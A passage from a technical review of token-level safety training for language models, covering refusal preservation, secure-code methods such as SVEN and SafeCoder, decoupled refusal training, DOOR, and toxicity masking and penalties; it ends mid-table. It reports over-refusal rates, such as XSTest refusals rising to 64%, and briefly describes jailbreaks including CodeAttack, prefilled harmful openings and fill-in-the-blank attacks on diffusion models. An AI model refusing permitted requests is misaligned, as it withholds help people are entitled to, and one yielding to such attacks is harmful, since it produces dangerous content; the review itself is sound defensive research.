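SafeHold is the only one of these three methods tested for over-refusal, and its rate of 2.7% is excellent. But in the same test, models that complied with 95% of malicious-code requests refused 59% of harmless prompts, which is hard to believe and casts some doubt on the measurement. The results are also very sensitive to the weight on the refusal term. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the average ASR was 69.7% with a weight of 0.5, 34.8% with 1.0 and 59.2% with 2.0. The model refused 20.1%, 0% and 23.7% of harmless prompts at those weights. Such a sharp optimum at exactly the default weight of 1.0 might be partly luck, and repeating the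 runs with different seeds would show how much.

SafeHold also trains new behaviour, whereas PACT and safety token regularization mainly try to preserve existing behaviour. The original models complied with 52% of the malicious-code requests, so a method that only preserved their behaviour would have left the ASR at that level.

### Harm that no refusal would have prevented

All three methods preserve refusals, so they can be expected to prevent only harm that the original model would have refused to produce. Emergent misalignment often starts with questions that no model should refuse. When a training example asks about a mild headache and the answer recommends a subtly dangerous dose, both the original and the fine-tuned model give "cannot" a low probability as the first word. A penalty on changes in the probability of refusal words therefore has almost no effect, while the ordinary loss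 trains the model to give the bad advice.

The same goes for code with hidden security holes. SafeHold's eight prompts all ask for something openly harmful, and a model could still refuse all of them while learning to write insecure code in response to other requests. None of the three methods has a published test on this kind of data.

Constraining the whole vocabulary also covers the words that carry the bad advice, which may be why a KL penalty nearly eliminated emergent misalignment in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments. The penalty was less effective against the bad advice itself. After training on the flawed medical answers with the penalty, Qwen2.5-7B still gave harmful answers to 35.8% of medical questions, compared with 51.7% without it. Kaczér and colleagues also tried LDIFS, a method that keeps the model's internal activations close to the original's, but it made almost no difference.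 With LDIFS, 20.2% of general answers were misaligned, compared with 19.8% without it. The restraint that may explain the results with random tokens therefore can't be assumed to work against emergent misalignment.

The interleaving results also suggest that examples of good answers to ordinary questions protect against this kind of harm better than more refusals do. Removing refusals from the added data lowered the rate of misaligned answers after medical training from 3.4% to 1.5%.

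## Teaching safer behaviour through selected parts of a response

Code-writing models often produce programs with security holes in reply to ordinary requests, even before any harmful fine-tuning. The user should still get the program, but without the hole, so refusing wouldn't help. The developer has to teach the model something new, and a selective method tries to limit this training to the tokens that determine whether the code is secure. Researchers first developed this approach for code, where programmers publish thousands of security fixes that show exactly what had to change.

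### Learning from security fixes

Suppose a program downloads data from a server:

```
def fetch(url):
    reply = requests.get(url, verify=False)
    return reply.json()
```

This code doesn't check the server's certificate, so an attacker could pose as the server. Replacing `False` with `True` fixes this. A standard comparison tool, called a diff, finds the change and gives a mask for each version. The old program's mask is 1 on `False`, the new program's mask is 1 on `True`, and both are 0 everywhere else.

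He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, used masks like these in a method called SVEN. They collected 803 pairs of programs from before and after a fix, covering nine kinds of vulnerability, and checked by hand that each change was a security fix. SVEN trains a prefix, a short series of vectors that the model processes before the prompt, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A prefix adds only about 0.1% to the model's size. One prefix steers the model towards secure code, and a second, meant for testing, steers it towards insecure code.

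The training loss has three parts. The ordinary loss on the changed tokens trains each prefix to produce its own kind of code, and a contrastive term on the same tokens makes the opposite prefix less likely to produce that code. A KL penalty on the unchanged tokens keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's.

The secure prefix raised the share of secure programs written by CodeGen, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, from 59.1% to 92.3% on 18 test scenarios. With 100 attempts at each problem in HumanEval, the model with the prefix solved 41.0%, against 41.6% for the original, but with one attempt the score fell by about a sixth, from 14.0% to 11.7%. He and Vechev describe its ability to write working code as closely matching the original's, which is true only of the 100-attempt result.

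They also compared masks of different precision. Training on whole programs, with no mask, gave the weakest control over security. The best combination was a character-level mask for the secure version and a line-level mask for the insecure one. The insecure version needs the coarser mask because many fixes only add code. If a fix wraps a value in a call to a cleaning function, everything in the old program remains in the new one, so a character-level mask for the old program is empty. A line-level mask still marks the line that was changed, which gives the model something to learn from.

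### SafeCoder's two masked losses

A year later, in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea while training a base model to follow instructions. They also automated the search for fixes. They filtered 145 million GitHub commits by keyword, then checked the code before and after each likely fix with CodeQL, which looks for known flaws without running the code. They kept a commit only if CodeQL found a vulnerability before and none after. This left 465 examples of 23 kinds of vulnerability, and SVEN's data brought the total to 1,268. For each pair of vulnerable and fixed code, GPT-4 wrote an instruction that described what the program should do without mentioning security.

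The method, SafeCoder, applies one loss to the secure program and another to the insecure one. With mₜ = 1 on the changed tokens and 0 elsewhere,

L(secure) = −Σₜ mₜ · log pₜ

L(insecure) = −Σₜ mₜ · log(1 − pₜ)

The second loss is the unlikelihood penalty. If the model gives `True` a probability of 0.3 and `False` 0.6 after `verify=`, the two losses are 1.20 and 0.92. The first loss raises the score of `True` with a gradient of magnitude 0.7 and lowers that of `False` with 0.6. The second also lowers the score of `False` with 0.6 and raises that of `True` with 0.45. The secure program therefore supplies the replacement token, which an unlikelihood penalty alone does not specify.

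The changed tokens make up about 9% of an average program. SVEN keeps the model's predictions on the other 91% close to the original model's, while SafeCoder applies no loss to those tokens. To keep the model useful, SafeCoder mixes in 5 to 12 times as many ordinary instruction examples as security examples. The table compares SafeCoder with training on the ordinary examples alone.

| Model | Secure programs, ordinary | Secure programs, SafeCoder | HumanEval, ordinary | HumanEval, SafeCoder |
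|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9% | 92.1% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| StarCoder-3B | 68.3% | 93.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6% | 91.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 69.9% | 90.9% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 89.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% |

Security improved substantially and consistently across model families. HumanEval scores fell slightly for all six models, though scores on MBPP, another programming test, mostly held steady.

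Without the masks, the share of secure programs dropped from 92.1% to 79.9% for StarCoder-1B and from 90.9% to 80.3% for Phi-2. This result is probably the most cited argument for masking in this field. Without masks, both losses act on the code that the two programs share. Up to the first difference, the ordinary loss pushes each token's probability p up with force 1 − p and the penalty pushes it down with force p, so together they pull it towards one half. A penalty on near-identical pairs therefore clearly needs a mask. But He and colleagues didn't test a mask on the penalty alone, so their result doesn't show whether learning from the secure program needs one too.

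The masks also didn't protect general coding ability. HumanEval scores were slightly higher without them, at 20.1% and 47.1%, presumably because the ordinary examples outweighed the conflicting signals.

SafeCoder also helped little with kinds of vulnerability that were missing from its training data. The average share of secure programs across four models rose from 57.9% to 59.5%, and only Mistral clearly improved. SVEN had done better in its own tests, where the share rose from 53.4% to 77.1% on four unseen kinds, but only from 49.1% to 57.3% on another thirteen.

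### Does masking still pay?

CodeQL checks programs for flaws, and HumanEval tests the model on unrelated problems, so neither shows that the secure programs work. A program could avoid a flaw by leaving out the risky feature that the user asked for.

CWEval, a newer test, runs each program to check whether it works and whether it is secure. *Secure-Instruct* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) used it to test SafeCoder's published models. The share of programs that were both correct and secure fell from 8.9% before any instruction tuning to 7.1% for CodeLlama, and from 12.5% to 11.5% for Mistral.

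Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, saw the same thing when they applied SafeCoder to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The model's score on CodeLMSec, which measures only security, rose from 75.9% to 87.2%, but the share of programs both correct and secure on CWEval's C and C++ tasks fell from 28.9% to 19.2%. The test is a little unfair because the model had already been through instruction tuning, and SafeCoder's developers say their method isn't designed for such models, but this objection doesn't apply to the published models.

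*Secure-Instruct* also examines whether pairs are worth collecting. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the training code from public descriptions of vulnerabilities, and two analysis tools checked it. One dataset had 856 pairs for training with SafeCoder's masked losses. The other had 15,600 secure programs for ordinary training without masks, and cost about $224 to generate.

When Li and colleagues cut the second dataset to roughly the size of the first, the two approaches did about equally well. Averaged over four models, 59.5% of programs were secure after masked training on pairs and 59.8% after ordinary training on secure code, compared with 50.8% before training. Ordinary training on all 15,600 programs reached 65.2%. The comparison is imperfect because the secure programs covered twice as many combinations of vulnerability and programming language, which may have made up for the missing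 masks. Even so, a developer who can generate secure code this cheaply may do better to generate more of it than to build pairs and masks.

Quan and colleagues instead bring token selection into reinforcement learning. The model writes a program, and a second, "teacher" model marks the tokens that implement something securely and lists any vulnerabilities. Token t then receives the reward

rₜ = r₀ₜ + α · sₜ − P/N

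where r₀ₜ comes from a general reward model, sₜ is 1 for the marked tokens and 0 for the rest, P is a penalty for the program's vulnerabilities, and N is its length. Only the middle term is selective. The penalty falls equally on every token of a flawed program, including the good ones.

Before reinforcement learning, training on finding and repairing vulnerabilities had brought the Qwen model to 32.7% on CWEval's C and C++ tasks. Reinforcement learning without the two added terms lowered this score to 30.8%, but adding them raised it to 38.5%. The score on HumanEval Pro, a harder version of HumanEval that tests general coding ability, rose from 65.9% to 69.5%.

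The Qwen scores on CWEval are all multiples of 1/52, which suggests 52 tasks, so the gap between 30.8% and 38.5% would be four tasks. The run without the added terms seems to have had no explicit reward for security. The experiment shows that rewarding security helps. Showing that rewarding individual tokens helps would require a control that uses the teacher's verdict as a single reward for the whole program.

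### Switching to a refusal at every position

Security fixes produce near-identical pairs of code, but a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request usually differ from the first word, so a diff would mark nearly everything. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan et al., 2024) avoids this problem by treating every position in a harmful answer as a place where the model should stop.

They start from the observation that models hardly ever refuse late. Across 800 attack prompts, Llama-3-70B-Instruct produced a refusal word within its first five tokens 441 times and later than that only twice. For a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r, their method, decoupled refusal training, minimises

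L = −log p( r | x, first k tokens of h ) − Σₜ log p( "sorry" | x, first t − 1 tokens of h )

The first term works like the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues, with a harmful opening of random length k. The second term is new and trains the model to switch to a refusal at every position in the harmful answer, so a 200-token answer provides 200 switches, while a recovery example provides one. This adds little computation, because teacher forcing gives the predictions at all positions in one pass. Both terms use the harmful answer only as context, so the model is never trained to produce its words.

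Yuan and colleagues trained base models on 60,000 ordinary instruction examples and 3,000 harmful requests. They took the safe replies from GPT-3.5 and the harmful ones from a Llama model they had deliberately corrupted. People judged the results. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-70B. CodeAttack hides a request inside a code-completion task, so the harmful question emerges only as the model fills in the code. CompletingAttack removes the chat formatting and lets the model continue the text.

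| Training | CodeAttack | CompletingAttack | Average of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 86.0% | 95.0% | 70.6% |
| + refusal after a harmful opening | 88.0% | 25.0% | 47.3% |
| + "sorry" at every position | 28.0% | 5.0% | 14.6% |
| + both | 21.5% | 4.0% | 8.8% |

Training the model to predict "sorry" at every position worked well by itself against CodeAttack, while training on refusals after harmful openings did nothing. General ability hardly changed, with GSM8K accuracy falling from 78.6% to 77.6%. The model also resisted attacks that supplied an opening that apologised and then promised to answer anyway, so it had learned more than to say "sorry" once.

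The model also refused more harmless requests, with its refusal rate on XSTest rising from 18.8% to 64.0%. One likely reason is that a harmful answer contains many harmless words, especially near the beginning, and the second term trains the model to stop after those too. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data lowered the refusal rate on the remaining examples to 18.0%, while the average attack success rate rose only to 13.2%. Because the added examples came from the same test set, the improvement would probably be smaller on other kinds of harmless requests.

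### Giving the important refusal words more weight

Within a refusal, some words matter more than others. After a harmful opening, "cannot" changes the direction of the response, while most of the words after it are routine. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, weight each refusal token by how much a better-aligned model prefers it:

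wₜ = ( aₜ / qₜ )^(1/τ)

Here aₜ is the token's probability under the better-aligned model, for example one trained with direct preference optimisation, and qₜ is its probability under the reference model. In the main experiments τ is 5, which makes the weights fairly mild. A token with probability 0.8 under the aligned model and 0.001 under the reference model gets a weight of 3.8. A token with the same probability under both models gets 1, and one that is half as likely under the aligned model as under the reference model gets 0.87.

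The method also makes harmful answers less likely, using **negative preference optimisation** (NPO). For a harmful text with probability p under the trained model and q under the reference, the NPO loss is

(2/β) · log( 1 + (p/q)^β )

NPO is the constrained loss of Qi and colleagues with the ratio inverted. Their loss limits how much training raises the probability of the text, while NPO lowers it. NPO starts at the same strength as simply reversing the ordinary loss, but weakens as the text becomes less likely. With β = 0.5, the value in these experiments, its strength fades as it does for the first token under the constrained loss, falling to 0.48 of its starting value when the text has become 10 times less likely. The loss can't go below zero, so training can't keep reducing it without limit.

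Zhao and colleagues combine NPO with refusals after harmful openings in a method they call DOOR. A second version, W-DOOR, also weights the refusal tokens. In both, ordinary training on harmless Alpaca examples makes up 80% of the total loss. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. Representation rerouting, an existing defence, trains a model so that its internal activations change direction when it starts to produce harmful text.

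| Method | ASR, harmful opening supplied | ASR, GCG | ASR, multi-turn | HellaSwag accuracy | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 57.7% | 40.9% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 56.4% | 39.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 56.5% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 57.3% | 44.0% |
| Representation rerouting | 33.8% | 4.5% | 21.3% | 57.4% | 40.4% |

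Most of the protection against supplied openings comes from training on such openings, and NPO and the weights add a few points each. The weights didn't help against GCG. They helped somewhat against multi-turn attacks, which lead up to a harmful request over several messages. The gain was larger on Gemma-2-2B, where ASR fell from 52.5% with DOOR to 34.7% with W-DOOR. Representation rerouting was far better against multi-turn attacks on Llama, so W-DOOR isn't the strongest defence overall.

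The over-refusal figures are hard to interpret. XSTest also contains some truly harmful prompts, and including them would explain why even the original model refused 41% of prompts. Each method, DOOR and W-DOOR, also has the same refusal rate on Llama as on Gemma to a tenth of a point, which would be an odd coincidence. If the figures are right, weighting raised refusals by about three points in both models. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some of the supplied openings were harmless, which taught the model to switch to a refusal unnecessarily.

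It's also uncertain how much of the difference between DOOR and W-DOOR comes from the weights. In the published formulas, DOOR applies NPO to the probability of the whole harmful response, while W-DOOR applies it to each token. If every token in a 200-token response becomes 5% less likely, the whole response becomes about 28,000 times less likely. The strength of the whole-response penalty then drops to 0.01, while the token-level penalty stays at 0.99. W-DOOR did reduce the probability of harmful tokens further, particularly late in a response. Zhao and colleagues credit the lower weight on unimportant refusal words, but the token-level penalty could also explain it.

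### Carrying refusals into other languages

A model may refuse a request in English but comply with the same request in Swahili. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, use the model's English behaviour to correct its behaviour in other languages. They run two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives the request in both English and another language, with an instruction to reason in English before answering in the other language. The student receives the request only in the other language and is trained to match the teacher's next-token predictions, so nobody has to write any responses.

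The loss at each token gets the weight

wₜ = ( 1 − Hₜ / log 32 ) · ( 1 − sₜ )

rescaled to average 1 over the response. Hₜ is the entropy of the teacher's 32 likeliest tokens, which is zero when the teacher is certain, and sₜ is the student's probability for the teacher's first choice. The weight is therefore high where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees. With the first factor at 0.9, a student probability of 0.2 gives 0.72 before rescaling, and a student probability of 0.95 gives 0.045.

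This formula has no term for safety, so a confident disagreement about grammar would count as much as one about safety. The tokens that GPT-4o labelled safety-critical had weights only 1.6 to 1.7 times as high as the others on average.

The benefit was correspondingly modest. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ASR on the MultiJail test, averaged over ten languages, fell from 21.2% to 3.3% without the weights and to 2.0% with them. But the weights helped in every setting Qin and colleagues tested, across four models and two benchmarks. In Swahili, which wasn't in the training data, Llama's ASR fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. Qwen3-8B's was still above 60%, mostly because its Swahili answers made no sense and the test counts those as failures. Accuracy on multilingual knowledge and maths tests was at or above the original level, though such tests wouldn't detect over-refusal.

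### Ending harmful text in diffusion models

Diffusion language models start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. They have no fixed first token to protect, and an attacker can give the model a harmful text with a few blanks to complete. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of refusing at any position to these models. The method blanks out random positions in harmful responses and trains the model to fill each one with the token that normally marks the end of a text. In safe responses, including safe replies to harmful requests, the model learns to restore the original words.

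DIJA, a fill-in-the-blanks attack of this kind, succeeded against the model LLaDA 82.9% of the time before A2D and 1.3% after. For another model, Dream, the rate fell from 84.4% to zero. LLaDA's average rate across five kinds of attack fell from 60.2% to 6.8%, and its maths and coding scores stayed about the same or improved. The software can also check the end token's probability at the first blank and stop immediately if it is high, which made refusals up to 19 times faster.

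A2D's training procedure labels a whole response as harmful without locating harmful spans, although Jeung and colleagues describe the method as acting on such spans. It uses the end token as the target for every blank in the response, including blanks where the original word was "the". In this respect it is the same as decoupled refusal training, but the over-refusal results differ greatly. A2D refused none of the harmless XSTest prompts. One possible reason is that its data also pair harmful requests with safe replies that the model must reproduce, so the model doesn't learn to stop because of the request alone. The A2D models had also already had safety training, whereas the 64.0% rate came from a base model.

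### When the decisive part has a location

A diff can find the decisive tokens when two texts do the same job and differ only in the property that matters. Commits often fail this condition because programmers rename variables or reorganise code alongside a security fix, and the diff marks those changes too. When He and Vechev trained SVEN on 19 times as many pairs without checking them by hand, the model became worse at both security and correctness. SafeCoder reduces the problem by skipping commits that change more than 40 lines or two files.

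If the flaw is a missing check, the insecure program has no wrong token to penalise, even in a clean pair. SafeCoder's penalty is then zero, and the model can learn only from the tokens added in the secure program.

Outside programming, developers could create pairs by editing a bad answer as little as possible. If an answer about headaches recommends a dangerous dose but is otherwise sound, an editor can correct the number, and a diff will identify the change. None of these studies tried this. The method would fail for an answer that plays down the patient's symptoms throughout, because the editor would have to rewrite most of it and the mask would cover nearly every token.

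## Lowering the probability of harmful tokens

TOSS and TAME only mask risky tokens, while SafeCoder and W-DOOR also penalise unwanted ones. Penalising is riskier than masking because an update that makes unwanted tokens less likely can also make good text less likely, so a developer needs to know when masking is enough.

The most direct comparisons use toxic text, such as insults, threats and obscenities. Classifiers can label it with little compute, and ordinary web pages contain enough of it for a model to learn to write it.

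An early penalty for such text was the CRINGE loss, which Adolphs and colleagues used in 2022 on their Reddit-trained dialogue model. Unlike the unlikelihood penalty, CRINGE picks a replacement for the bad token from the model's own likeliest next tokens and trains the model to prefer it. With p⁻ for the probability of the bad token and p⁺ for that of the replacement, the loss is

L = −log( p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻) )

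If the bad token has a probability of 0.6 and the replacement 0.2, training lowers the bad token's score and raises the replacement's, each with a gradient of magnitude 0.75. The replacement could itself be an insult, so Adolphs and colleagues repeated the process. The model wrote new replies, a classifier labelled them, and training continued on the results.

### Reading toxic text without learning to write it

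A model that moderates a forum has to recognise insults, and it learns to do so partly from insults in its training data. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps risky tokens in the input and changes only their loss. Its method, SLUNG, either masks the loss on these tokens or applies the unlikelihood penalty to them. In both versions the model is still trained to predict the harmless words after an insult, which encourages it to process the insult.

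The researchers started with a checkpoint from near the end of training for OLMo 1B, an open model whose developers had filtered its training data for toxicity. They trained it on 4 billion more tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit documents that had failed the filter. A classifier marked 34 million of the Reddit tokens as definitely toxic, 81 million as possibly toxic and 97 million as not toxic.

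The masked version left both the definitely toxic and the possibly toxic tokens out of the loss. The penalised version applied unlikelihood only to the definitely toxic tokens and trained normally on the possibly toxic ones, because penalising them had made the model slightly worse.

Ordinary training on the Reddit text made the model write significantly more toxic text than any other version. Both SLUNG versions avoided much of that increase and were better at recognising toxicity. Wang and colleagues measured recognition by fitting a linear classifier to the model's internal activations. Training only on the clean Reddit sentences didn't improve recognition. In shorter runs with up to 320 million Reddit tokens, masking worked better than the penalty as the amount of toxic text grew.

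In a second experiment, the model trained on short factual answers about invented authors, whose names were the risky tokens. After ordinary training, 34.3% of its answers contained a name. The share fell to 4.1% with masking and 1.5% with the penalty. In both cases the model still got over a fifth of the questions completely right, and it wrote "she" or "he" in place of the name.

The mask suppressed names well even though it does not penalize them. One likely reason is that many answers contain pronouns where a name could also stand, and those pronouns stayed in the loss, so the model still trained on an acceptable alternative. A mask might do much less where every training example has the unwanted word.

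### Finding toxic tokens by their influence

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, reached a less favourable view of leaving text out. They looked for toxic tokens with influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a piece of training data counted for slightly more. The score of a training token is

S = (g(toxic) − g(safe))ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇log pₜ

Here ∇log pₜ is the change to the weights that would make the token more likely. g(toxic) is the average change that would make a set of known toxic continuations more likely, and g(safe) is the same for harmless ones. H⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the training loss. Subtracting g(safe) keeps commas and words like "the" from scoring highly.

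The method then selects tokens as follows:

1. It keeps the tokens in the top 1% of scores.
2. It ranks documents by how many such tokens they contain and how high the scores are, because an isolated high score is often spurious.
3. It works down the ranking, taking each high-scoring token and one neighbour on either side.
4. It stops when it has 2% of all the training tokens.

The loss gives the selected tokens a negative weight:

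L = −Σ(other tokens) log pₜ + λ · Σ(selected tokens) log pₜ

Coalson and colleagues trained four small models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text, with four passes over the data and λ = 1. They sampled 25 short continuations of each test prompt. The toxicity columns give the share of prompts for which a classifier labeled at least one continuation toxic. Perplexity is measured on ordinary web text, and lower is better.

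| Model | Toxicity: ordinary training | Toxicity: toxic documents replaced | Toxicity: IF-Guide | Perplexity: ordinary | Perplexity: IF-Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 56.0% | 30.4% | 5.4% | 25.8 | 26.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 57.5% | 33.4% | 8.5% | 20.8 | 21.9 |
| Pythia-1B | 59.1% | 35.7% | 6.5% | 18.7 | 22.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59.3% | 35.0% | 8.5% | 17.8 | 23.0 |

Toxicity fell a lot, but the bigger models also became much worse at predicting text. Llama's perplexity rose by 29%, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.7% to 44.5%. Coalson and colleagues suspect that their training set was too small for these models.

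When they instead fine-tuned existing models with the same loss, the share of prompts that led to toxic text fell by a factor of 4 to 8, and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%. This is encouraging for fine-tuning, but the small rise in perplexity could understate the damage, because further training on web text would normally lower perplexity on web text.

The choice of classifier also makes the method look more effective. The same classifier selected the toxic examples for g(toxic) and classified the continuations. With a different classifier, built to detect implicit toxicity such as stereotyping, the figure for Pythia-1B fell only from 56.3% to 23.0%.

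### Why the two papers differ

Coalson and colleagues write that removing toxic tokens is not enough, but the experiment they cite removed whole training examples. Dropping the most influential 10% reduced toxicity by at most a tenth, and dropping half reduced it by a third while raising perplexity by 21%. They later compared masking with penalising on the same tokens, by setting λ to 0, and masking looked much better in that test. The table shows that test beside the results for OLMo.

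| Test | Ordinary training | Masked | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M: prompts drawing toxic text | 57.5% | 26% | 9% |
| Pythia-410M: perplexity on web text | 20.80 | 20.78 | 21.88 |
| OLMo 1B: perplexity on clean Reddit text | 17.41 | 17.14 | 17.91 |
| OLMo 1B: answers containing an author's name | 34.3% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| OLMo 1B: answers completely correct | 28.2% | 20.8% | 22.3% |

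The two papers' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. In both, masking removed over half of the unwanted output without raising perplexity. Penalising removed more but raised perplexity by about 5% compared with masking.

They differ on whether the remainder matters, in large part because they started from different models. OLMo had seen little toxic text, so it was enough to avoid teaching it any. The Pythia models learned everything from unfiltered web pages, and the method could select only 2% of the tokens. Any toxic text outside that 2% stayed in the loss and kept training the model to produce more. Unlike a mask, a penalty can counteract this. SLUNG's mask covered a much larger share, 115 million of the 212 million Reddit tokens.

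The tests also differ in strictness. Wang and colleagues checked only the most likely continuation of each prompt. Coalson and colleagues counted a prompt if any of 25 samples was toxic, which catches rare behaviour. If every prompt were equally risky, their figures of 57.5%, 26% and 9% would mean that about 3.4%, 1.2% and 0.4% of individual samples were toxic.

Which tokens a method selects can matter more than what it does with them. When Coalson and colleagues penalised high-scoring tokens without their neighbours, 43% of prompts still produced toxic text, a worse result than masking with one neighbour on each side. Penalising two neighbours on each side as well gave 45%, probably because most of the fixed token budget then went to harmless words. An optimum this narrow would be hard to find on a new dataset without a good test of toxicity.

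All of these models are small, and most had no safety training. The experiments measure what a model writes unprompted or after a rude opening, so they don't show whether penalising harmful tokens would make a chat model refuse harmful requests more often.

### One judgement for a whole response

Chat models usually meet penalties in another form, preference training. The data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a judgement of which is better. The most common method is **direct preference optimisation** (DPO). For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, its loss is

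L = −log σ( β · m ), where m = log( p(y⁺) / q(y⁺) ) − log( p(y⁻) / q(y⁻) )

p is the model in training, q is a fixed reference model, usually the starting point, and σ is the logistic function. The margin m measures how far training has shifted the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the loss raises the log-probability of every chosen token and lowers that of every rejected token with the same strength, β · σ(−βm). At the start of training m is zero, so with β = 0.1 the strength is 0.05 for every token, including both commas and tokens that state a dangerous dose.

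Suppose two answers about a headache both open with "Drink some water and rest", and then one recommends a safe dose and the other a dangerous one. Training raises the probability of the safe answer's tokens and lowers the probability of the dangerous answer's tokens. These effects cancel exactly on the shared opening because the context is the same in both answers. After the dose, the contexts differ. If both answers end with "see a doctor if it gets worse", training makes that advice more likely after the safe dose and less likely after the dangerous one. Both effects change the same weights, but they may not cancel. If the answers had opened differently, the effects wouldn't cancel exactly on any of the shared advice.

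DPO also doesn't require the chosen response to become more likely. If training makes the chosen response 150 times less likely and the rejected one a million times less likely, the margin still grows and the loss falls. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) notes that several earlier studies saw the probability of chosen responses fall during DPO training.

Coalson and colleagues' results suggest that DPO is also fairly weak at reducing toxic text. After DPO training on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, their four models still produced toxic text for 33% to 48% of prompts. On prompts where the original Pythia-1B preferred a toxic word, DPO lowered the average probability of toxic words only from 0.16 to 0.13.

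### Training on fewer tokens

Several methods apply the preference only to selected tokens. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed SePO, which uses a small helper model to select them, in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*. The helper trains with DPO on a random part of the data, and each token's score is the log of the ratio of its probability after that training to its probability before. The main model then trains on the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in the chosen responses and the lowest-scoring 30% in the rejected responses.

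The score has the same form as those in TOSS and TAME but comes from preference judgements. Yang and colleagues justify it by assuming that the value of a response is the sum of its tokens' values. This assumption is reasonable for a rude word but fits poorly when two harmless steps become dangerous in combination. The helper can be much smaller than the model it guides, by a factor of almost 17 in their experiments.

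*ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) selects tokens without a helper model. It trains only on tokens whose current probability is below the average for their response. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.25, the average is 0.41, so it trains on only the second and fourth. This method selected about 40% of tokens at the start of training and 45% to 49% by the end.

Adding this rule to DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, from 18.1% to 23.3% for Mistral-7B and from 25.4% to 29.4% for Llama-3-8B. The gains were smaller over SimPO, a DPO variant that averages over response length and needs no reference model. ConfPO scored 28.9% and 28.3% on the two models, compared with 27.1% and 27.0% for SimPO. Selecting the same number of tokens at random scored only 23.3% and 24.0%, so the gains depend on which tokens are selected.

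These results are about general preference, and Yoon and colleagues didn't report safety tests. The rule looks poorly suited to safety because, in a rejected response, it penalises only the words that the model was unlikely to write. After a harmful opening, a vulnerable model may give the next harmful word a probability of 0.9. ConfPO wouldn't penalise that word, whereas an unlikelihood penalty would penalise it most heavily.

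### Penalising tokens labelled as harmful

A method aimed at safety needs labels for harm. The streaming content monitor that Li and colleagues describe in *From Judgment to Interference* could supply them, because it scores each token for harm as the response appears.

To train it, they needed labelled tokens. They tried marking the tokens whose probability differed most between a safe model and an uncensored one, which is close to how TOSS finds risky tokens. They also asked GPT-4o-mini to delete as few words as possible to make a response harmless. They read the results and found neither method reliable. Instead, they had a language model label whole sentences and then marked the content words, such as nouns and verbs, in the harmful ones. This rule is crude because it marks "kitchen" in a sentence about making poison in a kitchen. It marked about a third of the words in harmful responses.

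Li and colleagues then used the monitor's scores as weights in DPO. They multiplied each rejected token's contribution to the margin by its harm score, so a harmless token receives almost no penalty. They started from an uncensored version of Llama-3.1-8B, and GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 1 to 10, where 10 was the least harmful.

| Type of harmful request | Before training | DPO | DPO with harm scores |
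|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 5.29 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Pornographic | 3.33 | 4.11 | 5.11 |
| Crime | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Privacy | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Emotional harm | 2.30 | 2.60 | 7.20 |
| Physical harm | 3.90 | 5.70 | 3.90 |
| Insult | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.60 |
| Immoral | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.90 |

The average over the eight types of harm was 3.5 for DPO and 4.2 for the version weighted by harm scores. About four-fifths of that gain came from emotional harm. On physical harm, the weighted version lost all of DPO's improvement. Both models remained very unsafe on crime and privacy. Helpfulness on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, was 5.61 for DPO and 5.42 for the weighted version.

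The comparison is also uneven because Li and colleagues used β = 0.1 for DPO and 0.05 for the weighted version. They call this application preliminary, and its results are too weak to show that harm labels improve DPO.

Ji and Wan (2026) report larger gains with a more recent method, *TLRS-DPO*, which keeps the full DPO loss and adds a second penalty on selected tokens of the rejected response. A token's risk is log(pₜ/qₜ), or zero if that is negative, where pₜ is its probability under the model being trained and qₜ is its probability under the reference model. A token therefore counts as risky if training has made it more likely. The threshold for selecting tokens is the median risk in the response plus κ times the typical distance from the median.

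For example, if five tokens have risks of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, the median is 0.2 and the typical distance from it is 0.1. With κ = 3, the threshold is 0.5, and only the last token gets the extra penalty. The penalty gets stronger during training.

| Method | Responses judged safe by Llama Guard | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
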